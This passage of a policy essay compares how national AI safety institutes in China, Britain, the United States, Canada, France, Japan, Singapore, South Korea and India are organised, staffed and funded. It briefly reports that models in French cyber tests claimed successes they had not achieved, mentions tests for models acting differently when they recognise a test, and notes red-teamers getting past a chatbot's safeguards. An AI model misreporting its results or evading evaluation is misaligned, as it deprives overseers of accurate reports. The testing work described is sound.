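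If the association exists for diplomacy, its diplomacy is limited to researchers, foreign institutes and embassy officials. Other people handle agreements between governments. If CnAISDA were China's voice on AI risk, as a simple version of the diplomatic view holds, it would have had a visible role in 2026.

Such a role could still develop, because the talks are moving towards subjects that trade officials can't handle alone. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on evaluating the risk of losing control of a model and on testing systems that behave differently once they recognise a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) also quotes fellow panellist Kyle Chan of Brookings on the importance of Beijing's official approval for any such exchange. Yao's team and the Shanghai laboratory work on closely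 related questions. Asia Society also considers this circle the most likely source of the working-level expertise and trust that a government channel will need.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built a larger diplomatic channel, the organisation of 29 founding states that opened in Shanghai in July 2026. Premier Li Qiang proposed it a year earlier, on the same day as CnAISDA's plenary. Official media said at the time that it was meant to deepen cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate governance better. A vice foreign minister invited others to help design it at a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations. Xi himself promoted the idea in November 2025.

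The new organisation's member governments can vote, pay contributions and sign agreements, while CnAISDA's members can do none of this on China's behalf. The two also differ in subject. CnAISDA was supposed to deal with the dangers of the most advanced systems, which only a few countries can build. Concordia AI thought the 2025 meeting had concentrated on cooperation among developing countries and gave risk less emphasis, and AI Frontiers saw the new organisation as part of a wider Chinese effort to spread the use of AI around the world.

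The two overlap most in helping poorer countries. CnAISDA called for such help in the last of its six Paris proposals, and an organisation of states is much better placed to provide it. Exchanges about testing methods are harder to transfer to such an organisation, because a safety institute that wants to compare results needs to talk to people who run tests. CnAISDA's members have such people, but an intergovernmental organisation would have to hire or borrow them, perhaps from the same members.

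Asia Society expected Beijing to steer any bilateral dialogue towards the United Nations and bodies that China leads. The Americans are unlikely to go along with this. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now, Bessent and He lead the two governments' talks on AI, and neither the new organisation nor CnAISDA has a public role in them.

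## The view that governments should employ the experts themselves

CnAISDA borrows all its known experts from other employers. Britain and the United States instead started from the assumption that a government itself needs to employ people who can test the most advanced AI models.

The first argument for government employment is that it makes access to unreleased models easier. Developers have commercial and security reasons to show these models to as few outsiders as possible. They can more easily trust a government office, which can vet its staff and keep results on secure computers, than a professor with students and other clients. Some tests also require secrets that only the state holds. For example, a tester may need to know classified details of how a weapon is made to judge whether a model's advice on it would work. A minister can also tell employees what to investigate first, whereas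 a professor can decline such a request, and the minister can then answer to Parliament for what the employees find.

Rishi Sunak still defends the British institute he founded on the grounds that checking AI companies is "the job of democratic institutions". He was quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), an article first published in The New York Times. He recalled a 2023 meeting at Downing Street where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that the pace of progress surprised even them. A government that relied on their briefings would presumably learn of advances even later than the companies did.

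Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, used a historical example to support this view in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a government needs "institutions with deep expertise to act" as well as laws. His comparison also shows a gap in the British arrangement, because the AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts but, unlike the factory inspectorate, no law to enforce.

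The American version of the view relies less on ministers. The Commerce Department put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so companies dealt with a measurement agency rather than a regulator or an intelligence service. Republican Senator Ted Budd defended this arrangement in a letter published in June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that NIST's experts had become a trusted resource for the leading developers by working with them as partners.

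### Britain's route from taskforce to institute

Britain's AI Security Institute took over its first researchers, advisory board and chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. It describes its design as "like a startup in the government", meant to combine the state's authority with the speed of a private company.

The institute hired quickly, growing from 23 technical researchers in its early months to more than 30, and then to over 100 by June 2026. Its recruits come from universities, technology companies and the intelligence agencies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the institute's simulated attacks on AI systems, joined after studying at Harvard and turned down a technology job in San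 Francisco.

Most of these people seem to be employees. Some could be on secondment, since the institute's job adverts, as copied by the job board Jobs Radar, state that benefits may differ for secondees. The adverts do not show how many people join this way.

The institute's leadership changed in the second half of 2026. In May its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she carried the institute's findings directly to the prime minister. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remained as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at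 Stanford. By late November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, whose names appear on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The external advisory board still exists. In 2026 the institute described its members as leaders in national security and machine learning, and named Yoshua Bengio as one of them. But the board has stayed in the background while the staff has grown. The directors wrote the institute's most serious public warning, which it sent to the prime minister in November 2026.

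It is less clear which ministry the institute now belongs to. It developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government abolished in 2026. According to the department's official page, three departments, including the Cabinet Office, took over its responsibilities. The Cabinet Office announced Leung's new post, which suggests that the institute moved there, but at the end of November the institute's website still listed it under the old ministry.

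The institute's budget is £66 million a year, up from about £50 million in 2025. It also has more than £15 million to award in research grants and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. The count of 100 covers only technical staff, so the whole institute, including policy and operations teams, must be larger than the "roughly 100 employees" in The Star's article. In October 2026, HM Treasury added £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury listed this as a single sum, so it can't simply be added to the yearly budget.

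### What the testers can do with an unreleased model

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to it, outsiders could not check whether the model's hacking abilities justified the decision. A sceptic might have suspected the company of calling the model dangerous to advertise it.

The British institute could check because Anthropic gave it access. According to The Star, no other government body outside the United States got access. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. One of its tests that spring simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

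A result like this shows companies that run large networks how soon they have to improve their defences, and it gives ministers a measurement from people who do not sell the model. Developers also benefit, as when Davies's team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and then gave the company the details so that it could repair them. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

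Accounts differ on how limited the institute's access is. The institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the training data and technical details. Testers without those details can measure what a finished model does, but will find it harder to explain why it does it or predict what the next model will do.

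The institute also shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a full report on how a model could help someone make a weapon would itself help people make one. However, the secrecy also means that outsiders cannot check part of the institute's record.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The best British evidence on whether public employees have an advantage in reaching ministers is how the prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to a letter from the institute's directors. They wrote to him on 29 November 2026. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, and had the letter published.

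*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The directors first reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They then warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter also described current safety methods as having "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

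Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also proposed four international guardrails as the basis for an agreement when Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The guardrails, as summarized in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), are that people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers must be open about risks, that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI must serve the public good.

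Burnham quoted the institute, named it as a source of his decision and let everyone read the text. This is better evidence of influence than anything on the public record about CnAISDA's experts.

But the letter was only one of several causes. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. On the Saturday before the hearing, he had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he told the committee that some people in the industry were asking for intervention. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the government suspected that the attackers had used AI tools. Reports of AI-assisted attacks in November had exceeded those of the previous six months combined. The letter probably strengthened the scientific basis for a policy that was already taking shape.

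Burnham, a Labour prime minister, also told Parliament that his Conservative predecessor Sunak deserved credit for creating the institute, which he called "a global asset". Other governments seem to agree. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year.

### The American institute and its outside members

The American institute began with a smaller staff and drew on more outside organizations. In February 2024 the Commerce Department set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to help NIST develop guidance on testing and managing risk. Experts who took part stayed with their own employers. They could comment on drafts or share methods, while the institute's own staff tested unreleased models under separate agreements with developers.

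When the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, it moved the emphasis from safety towards "innovation", according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The centre stayed inside NIST and continued to test models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration also gave the centre the more openly competitive task of studying Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions. CAISI published critical evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

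The centre's leadership then became unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted four days. According to the department's account in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a different direction.

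Others give a political explanation. In an August letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the decision. Khanna (2026) wrote that many people attributed it to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, and SAN gives Burns's ties to the company as the reason. The department's explanation doesn't contradict this, because it gives no reason for the change of direction. If the political explanation is right, the government turned away a qualified expert because of where he had gained his expertise.

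The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July, and neither he nor the department publicly explained why. Arvind Raman then became acting director, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Raman was already director of all of NIST, a post the Senate had only just confirmed him for. He came to NIST from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, and NIST (2026) announced his arrival on 6 July. In August Khanna expected a permanent nominee to take several more weeks, but none appears to have been announced by early December.

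### Executive Order 14409 and the pause in publishing

On 2 June 2026, between Fall's appointment and his resignation, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. The Federal Register published it three days later as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect federal systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with private companies on security.

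The order also changes who tests models. According to Budd's letter, the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The letter also says the NSA's director decides when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers. Budd does not list CAISI among the agencies given these tasks.

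Companies' cooperation is still formally voluntary. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order calls for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but states that it does not require licensing. Lawfare argues that the government's actions since then nevertheless amount to licensing.

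A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an anonymous online tracker, names Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, among the officials responsible and reports that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations by then. In response to the reports, Budd wrote to Cairncross on 26 June to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible.

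The pause was either partial or short. In July NIST published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its website. CAISI and the British institute had tested the model and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna's complaint in August was also narrower than Budd's in June. He objected that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, and he cited reports that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. So CAISI could still publish on a Chinese model's hacking abilities, but outsiders could no longer count on seeing the rest of its work.

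CAISI was also missing from some of the year's largest decisions. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the ban around the end of the month, once the Commerce Secretary was satisfied with the company's safety plan. Zhang writes in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* that CAISI had no central role, although it is part of the same department. Zhang adds that CAISI was not on the list of participating agencies in July, when the White House launched "Gold Eagle", a plan for a clearing house on cyber vulnerabilities.

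Washington still employs its own experts, since NSA analysts are public employees too. They have higher clearances than most NIST scientists and more influence in national-security arguments. On handling secrets and answering to political leaders, the order arguably follows the view more closely than CAISI did. However, a hospital choosing a model or a university group designing a safety test could use CAISI's published results but can't use classified ones. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together for this reason.

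### What politicians can do to their own testers

British experience is fairly reassuring on the usual worry about a public institute, which is that the next government will close it or change its purpose. Since Sunak founded the UK's institute, power has passed from the Conservatives to Labour and then from one Labour prime minister to another. The government renamed the institute in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced in Munich that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a trade body's copy of the announcement, also mentions crime prevention. The government later abolished the institute's parent ministry. The institute's staff and budget grew throughout these changes.

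The American case is more worrying, and a change of government explains only part of it. The new name and emphasis followed an election, but the removal of Burns, the reported halt to publishing and the transfer of testing work to security agencies all happened within a single administration, and some of them reversed or weakened arrangements it had set up itself. At a more senior level, the administration also replaced the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with the Pentagon's chief information officer in November, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (2026). She still needs the Senate's approval, so the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, is running the cyber office in the meantime on top of his intelligence and AI duties, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*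 (2026).

Supporters of public employment can reply that elected leaders are supposed to direct the state's experts. If a president thinks cyberattacks matter more than biased answers, the testers should follow his priorities, and voters can judge him for it. This argument is persuasive about what the testers study but less so about what they publish, because voters and legislators cannot judge a decision if the government withholds the evidence behind it. An institute's staff could take their priorities from ministers and still be free to publish by default, with a stated reason for each exception. No such rule seems to have protected CAISI in June.

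The British and American institutes are built in much the same way. Both sit inside the executive and depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. The British institute has so far had the support of three prime ministers in a row. In the United States, a Republican senator and a Democratic congressman wrote letters defending CAISI's work in the summer of 2026, but it did not get a permanent director as a result.

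### The competition for staff

Most offers from the British institute are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year in basic salary and technical allowance, plus a pension contribution. This is high pay for British public servants but low for people who can test frontier models. Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there.

Some of them call the job a "tour of duty", which is realistic. A researcher may accept lower pay for a few years in return for early access to several companies' models and a chance to affect policy. The AI Security Institute recruits on this basis. It promised "direct lines to No. 10" in an August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, where it also called itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind. Its staff growth suggests the offer works. But short stays mean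 the institute has to keep replacing people who know how its tests work, and some of those who leave will go to the companies it tests. Hogarth sold a valuable stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest when he joined, which most governments could not ask of every recruit.

Money limits the American centre much more. The Star's article puts its funding for 2026 at about $10 million. At the exchange rate the article uses, the British institute's £66 million is worth about $88 million, nearly nine times as much, although most of the leading developers are American. CAISI can also draw on the rest of NIST and on outside members, so it has more resources than its own budget suggests. But experts considering a government job will also notice that Burns lost his after four days, apparently because of a previous employer, and the centre needs people with that kind of experience.

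A smaller country might not be able to compete at all. It would have to persuade a few dozen rare specialists to leave universities and companies that may already be short of them. Britain had an unusual advantage because Google DeepMind and several strong universities were already nearby.

### Testing by permission

The most serious drawback is that neither institute can make a company hand over a closed model. In an urgently worded statement on 30 November, Burnham still only "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

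A company that grants access can also control what others learn from it. At the committee hearing, Liam Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its work, and asked whether the leading developers would accept the prime minister's principles. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to them directly and that they were worried too, but he did not mention a commitment from any of them. The Anthropic case also shows that companies give access to people who are not public employees, since a private evaluator had seen the evidence that was withheld from the public.

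Governments depend on companies for more than access. The Treasury's October package included £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This may be a good deal for the public, but losing the companies' support would be awkward for the government.

Defenders reply that companies gain from the tests, because skilled attackers report weaknesses to them privately and customers trust a good result from a government institute more than the company's own word. Voluntary access also let the British institute start testing models within months of its creation, while a law might have taken years and might have specified the wrong tests. They conclude that a government should build up its expertise first and legislate once it knows what to require, which is close to what Sunak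 proposed in 2023.

Open models also help, because anyone can download them, so a government can test them without asking the developer. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. As the gap narrows, governments can test more powerful systems without permission. But they can only do so after the model is public, when nobody can recall it if the tests reveal problems.

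These replies are good reasons for starting with voluntary testing but weaker reasons for stopping there, because a company has the least incentive to cooperate when it expects a bad result or fears losing a race. The Anthropic export ban showed that a government can stop a model, but the American officials who had that power did not do the testing. The same gap between expertise and authority is a problem in the US-China talks.

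Narayan has said that Britain will legislate "wherever necessary", and a law might include something like Burnham's guardrail on independent checks. He told the committee that the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. If Parliament made that a legal right, the institute's staff could enter without the invitation they now need.

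## The view that existing research centres should be joined under a public office

A government that can't outbid AI companies for testers may still have good computer scientists in its universities, national laboratories and cybersecurity agency. The last of the four views is that it should leave them in their jobs and set up a small public office to connect them. The office would tell the scientists what the government most needs to know, pay for the extra work, deal with institutes abroad and take responsibility for the results.

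Part of the appeal is the low cost, since the state already pays for the laboratories and many of the salaries and needs new money only for new projects and the office. A network can also draw on more kinds of expertise. A cryptographer, a specialist in measurement and a law professor can all contribute to AI safety, but few of them would give up their careers to join one new agency. The research centres would also survive if a later government closed the office.

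The argument depends on the public office as much as on the scientists. Without the office, professors who know one another can still hold a workshop, but they can't commit the government to anything, and no minister has to answer for their results.

Several governments gave reasons like these when they announced their institutes. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) promised to "leverage existing expertise" at the country's research bodies. France wanted its institute to bring together national specialists "already in existence", according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*. The EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* records that Japan's economy ministry offered the knowledge and contacts it had built up through two of its existing organisations. The Digital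 Trust Centre's *About us* says that Singapore's institute set out to "pull together Singapore's research ecosystem".

These texts are good evidence of what the governments wanted, but they don't show that the arrangement saves money or works well. Some governments were also in a hurry. Canada announced its institute in the same month that the international network of institutes first met, and France announced its own less than two weeks before the Paris summit. A government can announce that it is joining existing bodies long before it could hire staff for a new one.

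### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has three parts. An office in the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign institutes. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity based in Toronto, funds projects researchers propose. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, carries out projects the government wants. In 2026, the institute's official page still described it as led by the ministry, with CIFAR and the council supplying the research.

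The government gave the institute C$50 million over five years. More than half of that, C$27 million, went to CIFAR for a programme that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) calls independent. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, a public database of federal funding, lists the agreement. In its June 2026 strategy, the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

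CIFAR, rather than the ministry, chose the programme's scientific leaders. It named Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis as co-directors in December 2024, according to its announcement, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024). Papernot works on computer security and privacy at the University of Toronto, and Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal. They chair a research council that advises CIFAR. CIFAR held an open call for three of the council's seats, asking applicants for a CV and a statement of at most 250 words. Council members meet monthly by video and receive a small honorarium.

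Canada's council members come from a fairly narrow circle, despite an open call. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists eleven people, including the co-directors. Eight of them hold posts or research chairs at one of Canada's three national AI institutes (Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton). Mila and Vector also run projects under the programme. As in China, the same few people repeatedly serve on committees together, but outsiders can see what the Canadian council is for, who sits on it and how some members were chosen.

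In its first year the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects. In one, the Vector Institute tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. In another, Mila began work on protecting vulnerable users of companion chatbots. By February 2026 the number of projects had risen to as many as 16, and the newest received C$165,000 each, according to CIFAR (2026).

The National Research Council had meanwhile started 13 projects on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Officials wrote the note to help the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, answer questions about the institute in Parliament. It also describes the institute's clearest finished product, a research agenda on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound) published in July 2025 for the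 international network. Canada and Australia lead that line of research together.

Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the co-directors planned to begin with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility that AI could threaten human survival. The institute's mandate is wider. Its official page covers impersonation and fraud, but also systems that may be dangerous or "hinder human oversight".

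Canada made its largest recent investment in AI safety outside the institute. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* reports that in September 2026 Solomon described the country's role as "very leading" because it was investing C$150 million in Yoshua Bengio's work on building safer AI. That is three times the institute's original budget. The government evidently did not regard its network as the only way to use a famous scientist, and it funded Bengio's ambitious project directly.

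### France

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. Two public bodies steer it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise.

INESIA has four members: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; PEReN, a state centre of technical expertise for digital regulators; and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. They bring considerable experience. LNE (2025), for example, reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software and robots, over more than 15 years. That is far longer than any AI safety institute has existed, though most of those systems had little in common with a frontier model.

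The members employ the experts, so in practice each member chooses whom to assign. LNE says that France 2030, the state's investment plan, supports INESIA, but public descriptions give no clear separate figure for its budget. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems in the autumn of 2026. The programme covers the same subject as INESIA, but it is unclear how much of it belongs to INESIA and how much to Inria alone.

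In a May 2025 dossier, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle*, French ministers presented INESIA as a first in Europe, which is true only if Europe excludes Britain. Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, had wanted something stronger. Its *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* called for a national AI authority that would rigorously evaluate the most advanced systems and help companies manage their risks, starting with an evaluation centre in 2024. France built something like the centre in 2025 but did not create the authority.

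INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). Its main technical piece is a report by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN on what AI models can do in cybersecurity. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux à des* (Boero, 2026) describes tests on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and on a replica of a road tunnel, where models took control of the ventilation fans. The models were impressive in places and failed in others. They also reported successes they had not achieved, so a tester who trusted a model's own account of an attack would overestimate how well the attack had worked.

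This work supports the case for joining existing bodies. The tunnel test required specialists in industrial control systems and specialists in language models, and France already employed both. A new agency would have had to recruit or borrow the control systems specialists.

On the same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN released PANAME with the CNIL, the French privacy regulator, which is not a member of INESIA. PANAME is a free, open-source set of tools that attacks a model to find out whether it has memorised personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). INESIA has also analysed what advanced AI means for national security, including how frontier models speed up automated attacks, according to Marchive (2026, *IA et sécurité*). National security and data protection are natural subjects for the agencies involved. Loss of human control over AI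 is less prominent in the accounts of this first batch.

### Japan

Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. Its secretariat is inside the IPA, a public information technology agency now called the Innovation Platform Agency.

Two committees sit above the secretariat. A council in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's coordinating ministry, reviews government policy on the subject. A steering committee inside the institute, chaired by its director, assesses projects and reports to the council. An overview from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists 12 ministries and five other organisations as participants in July 2026. The ministries, which numbered ten at the end of 2024, include defence, health and agriculture. The other organisations are the IPA itself and four research bodies, among them the National Institute of Informatics and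 RIKEN, Japan's large natural science institute.

Most of the secretariat's staff are secondees, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024). The organisations that lend them therefore have a large influence on who Japan's AI safety experts are. In June 2024, Akiko Murakami was the executive director and five teams inside the IPA did the daily work, according to an early presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024).

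Her deputy, Kenji Hiramoto, knew how several of the participating ministries worked before he had to coordinate them, which may be more useful for running such a network than a record of research on frontier models. He joined the technology company NTT Data in 1990, advised the economy ministry and the Cabinet Secretariat on information technology, and later directed data strategy at the government's Digital Agency. When he became the institute's secretary general, he kept his post as director of the IPA's Digital Infrastructure Centre.

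The institute's annual budget is not clear from its public descriptions. In September 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) published a catalogue of AI safety projects at its research partners. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, was automating red teaming over several turns of conversation, since some attacks succeed only gradually. RIKEN was studying the principles behind adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to make a model fail. The IPA was surveying trends in AI security.

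A foreign institute can use this catalogue to find out whom to contact in Japan about a particular topic. CnAISDA has not published anything similar, although it introduced itself as China's contact for institutes abroad. But the catalogue is weak evidence that the Japanese institute has led to more safety research, because its partners would probably have done much of this work anyway.

In a report on 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute compared the American, British, European and Japanese arrangements and concluded that their differences make international coordination harder. It considered its own place within a government agency an advantage because it can promote national policy directly. This claim is reasonable, although an institute can be expected to speak well of its own design. A secretary general who works for a public agency and reports to the Cabinet Office has a regular route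 to ministers, which professors in a loose network lack.

### Singapore, South Korea and India

Singapore did the least to create an institute, because it gave the title to an existing centre. In 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, appointed Nanyang Technological University (NTU) to set up a Digital Trust Centre. IMDA and the National Research Foundation put S$50 million into it, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. The centre's first subjects included privacy protection and digital identity. On 22 May 2024 IMDA gave it the additional role of Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

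The S$50 million is the budget of the whole centre, and the government committed it before anyone had proposed an AI safety institute. The university hosts the researchers, while the authority works on testing with them and connects them to government policy. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists a November 2024 testing event among its activities. IMDA held the event with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. Singapore and Britain lead the international network's joint tests in several languages, and Canada contributed the tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

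South Korea's institute is a unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state research body. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* reported that ETRI's president was looking for a prominent outsider to run it and had hinted at an executive from the technology company Naver. But in November 2024 the science ministry announced that Kim Myung-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University who specialises in information security and AI ethics, would be director until 11 November 2027 (Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*).

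Kim has much in common with the professors around CnAISDA, but unlike them he has a job title and a term of office, and a ministry announced both. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also gives the institute a basis in law.

At the opening, Kim called the institute "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and compared its small staff with the British institute's 130 people, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation*. Companies, universities and research centres joined a consortium around it the same day. Its resources have probably improved since then. Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that in October 2025 Kim expected "sharply increased funding" for 2026 and planned to spend it on testing.

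India's design is the closest to a pure network. Its institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The government published the plan in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (January 2025). The mission provides a hub, which universities, research centres and companies join to take on projects. In its call for partners, IndiaAI asked for home-grown research suited to the developing world.

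Organisations had until 9 June 2025 to apply. Each successful applicant must set up its own "AI Safety Institute Cell" for its allocated work, according to a copy of the call on fundsforNGOs. A common problem with networks is that a university may belong to one for years without anyone on campus being responsible for it. With a cell, the ministry has a group it can ask what has been done. In March 2026 the hub-and-spoke model was still in place, and officials described the institute's tools and frameworks as under development (New India Samachar, 2026).

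### What sets the Chinese network apart

Academic networks are common among AI safety institutes, so CnAISDA's use of universities and state laboratories is not unusual. The table compares it with the six others.

| Country | Public body in charge | Who chooses the experts | Published money | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Office in the industry ministry | CIFAR for its research programme; the National Research Council for its own staff | C$50 million over five years; C$50 million more promised in 2026 | Synthetic content, reliable models, human oversight |
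| France | Defence and national security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Four member organisations | No separate figure clear | Cybersecurity, national security, privacy |
| Japan | Cabinet Office council; secretariat at a public agency | Largely the organisations that lend staff | No separate figure clear | Testing methods, guidelines and standards |
| Singapore | IMDA, with a university centre | The university centre | S$50 million for the whole centre | Testing, safer design, content |
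| South Korea | Science ministry, through ETRI | ETRI and the science ministry for the director | Increase expected for 2026 | Testing, malicious use |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry | The ministry picks partners, which pick their staff | No separate figure clear | Home-grown tools for local needs |
| China | None publicly in charge | Eight member institutions; a list of names on a website | None known | International cooperation, including on catastrophic risk |

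The clearest difference between CnAISDA and its counterparts in the other six countries is the public office responsible. Each counterpart has an identifiable ministry or agency that runs it or supervises its host, whereas for CnAISDA there is only an official's confirmation that the government backs it.

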